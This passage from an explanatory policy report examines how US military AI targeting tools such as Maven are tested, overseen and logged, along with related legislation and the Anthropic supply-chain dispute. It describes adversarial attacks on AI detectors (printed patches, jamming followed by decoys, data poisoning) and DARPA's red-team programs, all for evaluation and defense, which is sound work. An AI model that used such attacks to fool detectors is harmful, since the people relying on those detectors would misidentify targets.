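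If the team can't fix a flaw before the system is due, the authorizing official can refuse permission or approve the system with a written plan that states the remaining risk. An authorized system can therefore have a serious weakness that an official knows about and has accepted.

The guide leaves it to other Pentagon documents to specify how accurate a model should be, and it doesn't cover zero trust. It doesn't apply to systems already in operation, but it encourages their owners to use it for upgrades and annual reviews.

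Cyber testing has a separate guidebook, whose 2020 edition described six phases. Testers first study the security requirements and map the ways an attacker could get in, then look for flaws with the developers' help, and then attack as an enemy would. The last two phases repeat the cooperative search and the attack under operational conditions. Version 3.0 followed in June 2025, according to Astrion, a defense contractor. The Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* explains that developmental cyber testing is compulsory for all the department's systems, including prototypes, and should show how well a system survives attack while doing its mission. The Army found with NGC2 that testing a prototype early is useful.

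### Why a pass says little about the next war

A detector's average accuracy can hide poor performance in some types of terrain. Suppose 90 percent of the test images show desert and 10 percent show forest, and the detector is right on 98 percent of the desert images and 68 percent of the forest images. Its overall score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent, but in a campaign fought in forests it would be right about 68 percent of the time.

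Testing every kind of terrain thoroughly takes a lot of data. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, a detector needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent to reach 90 percent precision. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 civilian objects without one false alarm, because a detector with a 0.1 percent rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing that test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Four types of terrain, three sensors and two seasons make 24 combinations, so testing each one would take about 72,000 correctly labeled objects. Testers can use fewer if they have good reason to think the detector performs similarly in several combinations, but their results then depend on that assumption.

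A new version of a model can score higher than the old one and still make mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old version classified 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one classifies 960. The new version may have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. Analysts who had learned the old version's weaknesses don't know the new ones. Comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal the 30 new mistakes, but testers can find them by running both versions on the same images and checking each one they classify differently.

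Sometimes the whole model changes. Staff used Anthropic's Claude with Maven during the Iran war, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok also contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Test results for one model are not evidence about the other, even if users see the same screen.

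A new opponent is the hardest change to test for, because it can study the system and adapt. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter on the Pentagon's test ranges and staff, warns that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon produces validated simulations of them. Recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated, and a system that works against both may still fail against a different threat.

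### DARPA's red team

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in 2019 to study attacks on AI models and defenses against them. GARD's researchers released public tools for testing models against attacks, and photographs of printed patches in real settings. These let different teams test their defenses against the same attacks, but most of the work took place far from a battlefield.

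DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program, launched in 2025, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The team would combine attacks on the AI models with cyber intrusion, electronic warfare and physical tricks, as a real enemy would. For example, an enemy could jam a drone's link so that it has to rely on an onboard detector, then show that detector a decoy.

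SABER focuses on autonomous vehicles, so its findings may not apply to a platform like Maven, where targeting data passes through databases, language models and people. A red team can show that an attack works, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is robust, because the team may have lacked time or imagination.

### A smaller test office

DOT&E checks whether the military services have tested their major systems adequately, and it reports to Congress and the defense secretary. Since December 2024, it has had a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

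In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 46, and to end its contractor support. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be too small to oversee critical programs.

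Testing continued after the staff cuts at DOT&E because the services run most of the tests themselves, but fewer people outside the services could tell Congress that a test was too easy. Carroll Quade, the acting head who signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), took over an office with the same legal duties and far fewer people to carry them out.

DOT&E now plans to study the makeup of the Pentagon's whole test workforce to find out what expertise is missing after the recent reductions. It already says that measuring the performance and risks of AI systems takes more people skilled in software integration and data analysis, and that cyber red teams need more members, including some who understand AI-based attack and defense. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves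 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Does Directive 3000.09 cover Maven?

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst's explanation that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

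Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests after changes to check that safety features still work.

The 2023 directive regulates weapons, so it doesn't directly cover software that only recommends targets. If an officer selects a truck that Maven flagged, the officer has chosen the target, so the missile is at most semi-autonomous and generally doesn't need the senior review. A system that shapes thousands of strikes can therefore get less scrutiny under the directive than a small drone that selects one target by itself.

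This may change soon, if it hasn't already. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

Britain's rules are broader. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to all AI that British defense organizations develop or use, including decision-support systems. It requires them to name officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks and check each system throughout its life. NATO's six principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, are broader still but much less specific.

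| Rule | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | What it asks of testing |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not directly | Realistic tests of weapons, repeated after changes |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Assurance throughout the system's life, matched to its risks |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | Testing within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life |
| US defense act for 2026 | Yes, if enough people use it | A standard assessment, which the Pentagon must design |

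None of the four sets a maximum error rate. A single limit wouldn't suit every use, but without any limit, the organization that wants to use a system also decides how accurate it has to be.

### The 2026 defense act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) nearly every year to set defense policy. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025. Basumallik and colleagues analyze the act's main AI provisions, three of which are relevant to targeting.

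Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The Pentagon must extend the framework to contractors through its purchasing rules, after weighing the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also called for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for the tests described above.

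Section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and test procedures. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of the major systems in use are due by January 2028. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a tool that 80 special operations analysts use to find people might not, even though a tool's danger doesn't depend on how many people use it. Basumallik and colleagues are unsure how the Pentagon will assess smaller systems.

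Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and explain why. Since the directive doesn't directly cover decision support, Congress won't learn much about Maven from these notices.

### The bills of 2026

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, which Just Security compares.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
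| RAIDA Act | Coons, Reed | Certify and test AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban three uses, including lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Keep audit records for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design and test systems so that people understand and control them |
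| WARP Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study how AI affects the skills and judgment of personnel |

Schiff's bill has the most complete test requirements. It would require the Pentagon to examine how people and machines work together and to test systems in settings with a realistic civilian presence, so a detector couldn't earn a high score just by being tested on a range full of tanks.

Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but only if a system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. This is one of the few measurable standards in the bills. Maven's detector would have failed it on the 2024 figures for recognizing tanks, since soldiers did better. But much depends on the choice of test, because the same detector might beat a person who had to search ten hours of video.

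The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 in June. Section 1647, which covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, would require tests against adaptive opponents, training in how to question a system's output, and a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that it would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget.

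The House version is less detailed but clearer on decision support. It would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, which would cover Maven. House members also wanted speed, and one section title in a House Armed Services subcommittee draft refers to a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

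Neither version became law during the autumn. The House passed its bill in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft.

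The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a newer text dated December 8, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its research and testing title has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs, and a trial of automated data security for AI systems. None of this binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass a text and the president signs it.

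Even the Senate bills have large gaps. Just Security points out that they focus on the final decision to use force and barely address AI that develops or nominates targets earlier on. They don't limit the pace of strikes or specify how much time a reviewer needs. None systematically requires an assessment of the likely harm to civilians before the military starts using a system.

### Should logs show whether AI shaped a strike?

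In February 2024 an American air strike killed an Iraqi student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about it, US Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Its spokesperson then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of 85 strikes that its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, had linked to AI.

The second statement is about one strike, so it doesn't prove that the Pentagon can't tell for any past strike. The spokesperson may only have meant that nobody had matched Moore's figure of 85 to individual targets. Still, the question would have been easy to answer if the records had shown which tools the staff used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets.

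KTVZ reports that Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI doesn't make lethal ones. Without logs, outsiders can't verify this. Adam Smith, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, and Mike Rogers, its Republican chairman, both said that lawmakers couldn't see in enough detail how the military used AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

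There is a serious argument that this question matters less than it seems. A Lawfare article published after the Minab strike argued that the problem was not whether AI had been part of the targeting chain. Whether or not AI is used, the commander is responsible for a wrongful strike, and an outdated database entry can get people killed. Investigators who focus on AI's role could miss the ordinary errors that caused the deaths.

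Logs help staff trace errors as well as assign blame. If a model version mislabeled a tractor as a tank, staff need a list of every other target it labeled, preferably before anyone strikes them. They can only make that list if each record shows the model, its version, what it received and what it displayed. A log should also show what the analyst opened and changed, and when.

Storage is a weak objection to keeping a complete log. If software proposed 5,000 targets a day and each record with its images took 20 megabytes, a day's log would fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an enemy who obtained the log would learn how the force finds its targets, so the force should encrypt its logs and restrict who reads them. Small units that lose their connection would also have to store records locally and risk their capture.

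No log can fully show how much AI influenced a decision. Suppose a model moves a warehouse from 400th to 40th on a list, and officers have time to consider only the first 100. They may then judge the warehouse entirely by themselves and not mention AI in their notes, even though they would never have looked at the warehouse without the model. A log would need to include the rankings, not only the final approval, to show this influence.

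The Senate committee's text would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Just Security finds that the Senate bills give little guidance on what information investigators would need. "Logic" is hard to define for a neural network with millions of weights, so the Pentagon could meet the rule with a fluent explanation that the model generated afterward. A saved copy of the model and its input would be better evidence, because an investigator could rerun the model on the same input.

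### Is a supplier's control a risk or a safeguard?

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise that the military wouldn't use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, for example by analyzing location data bought from companies. According to the Brennan Center, the request came after Claude's reported use in the raid on Venezuela. The Pentagon refused and labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

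Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

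The government's argument has a sound technical core. Whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse to do, whoever updates it can change its behavior, and whoever hosts it can cut off access. A commander who has planned a strike around a model needs it to still work when the strike begins. A disgruntled employee or a foreign spy inside the supplier could also misuse these powers.

Access to an AI model can disappear quickly. In June, the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company responded by removing access for everyone, Just Security reports.

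But the same argument applies to every supplier. xAI and OpenAI train their models too, and a company that accepts all of the Pentagon's terms could still ship a faulty update or employ a spy. A promise about how the military will use a model gives the supplier no extra technical control over it. If the danger is technical control, banning one company removes only the danger posed by that company.

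Those who see a supplier's restrictions as a safeguard can point out that the supplier often knows a model's weaknesses best. Telling a customer not to use the product for a certain job may prevent an accident, especially if the law doesn't forbid that use and the official test office has lost half its staff. The weakness in this view is that suppliers aren't accountable to the public. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a private firm that could switch off a weapon in wartime would hold a power that most democracies reserve for elected governments.

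The Pentagon could resolve part of the conflict by keeping its own copy of a model on its own network, testing each update before accepting it, and keeping the previous version in case the new one failed. The Department of Defense's security guide already recommends secure model storage and describes software packaging that lets teams return to an earlier version. Under this arrangement, a supplier could not suddenly change the model or turn it off. The supplier could still have trained the model to refuse certain tasks, but testers could look for refusals before anyone depended on it. However, the military would run older models and wait longer for security fixes, which conflicts with Hegseth's wish to have the newest models within a month.
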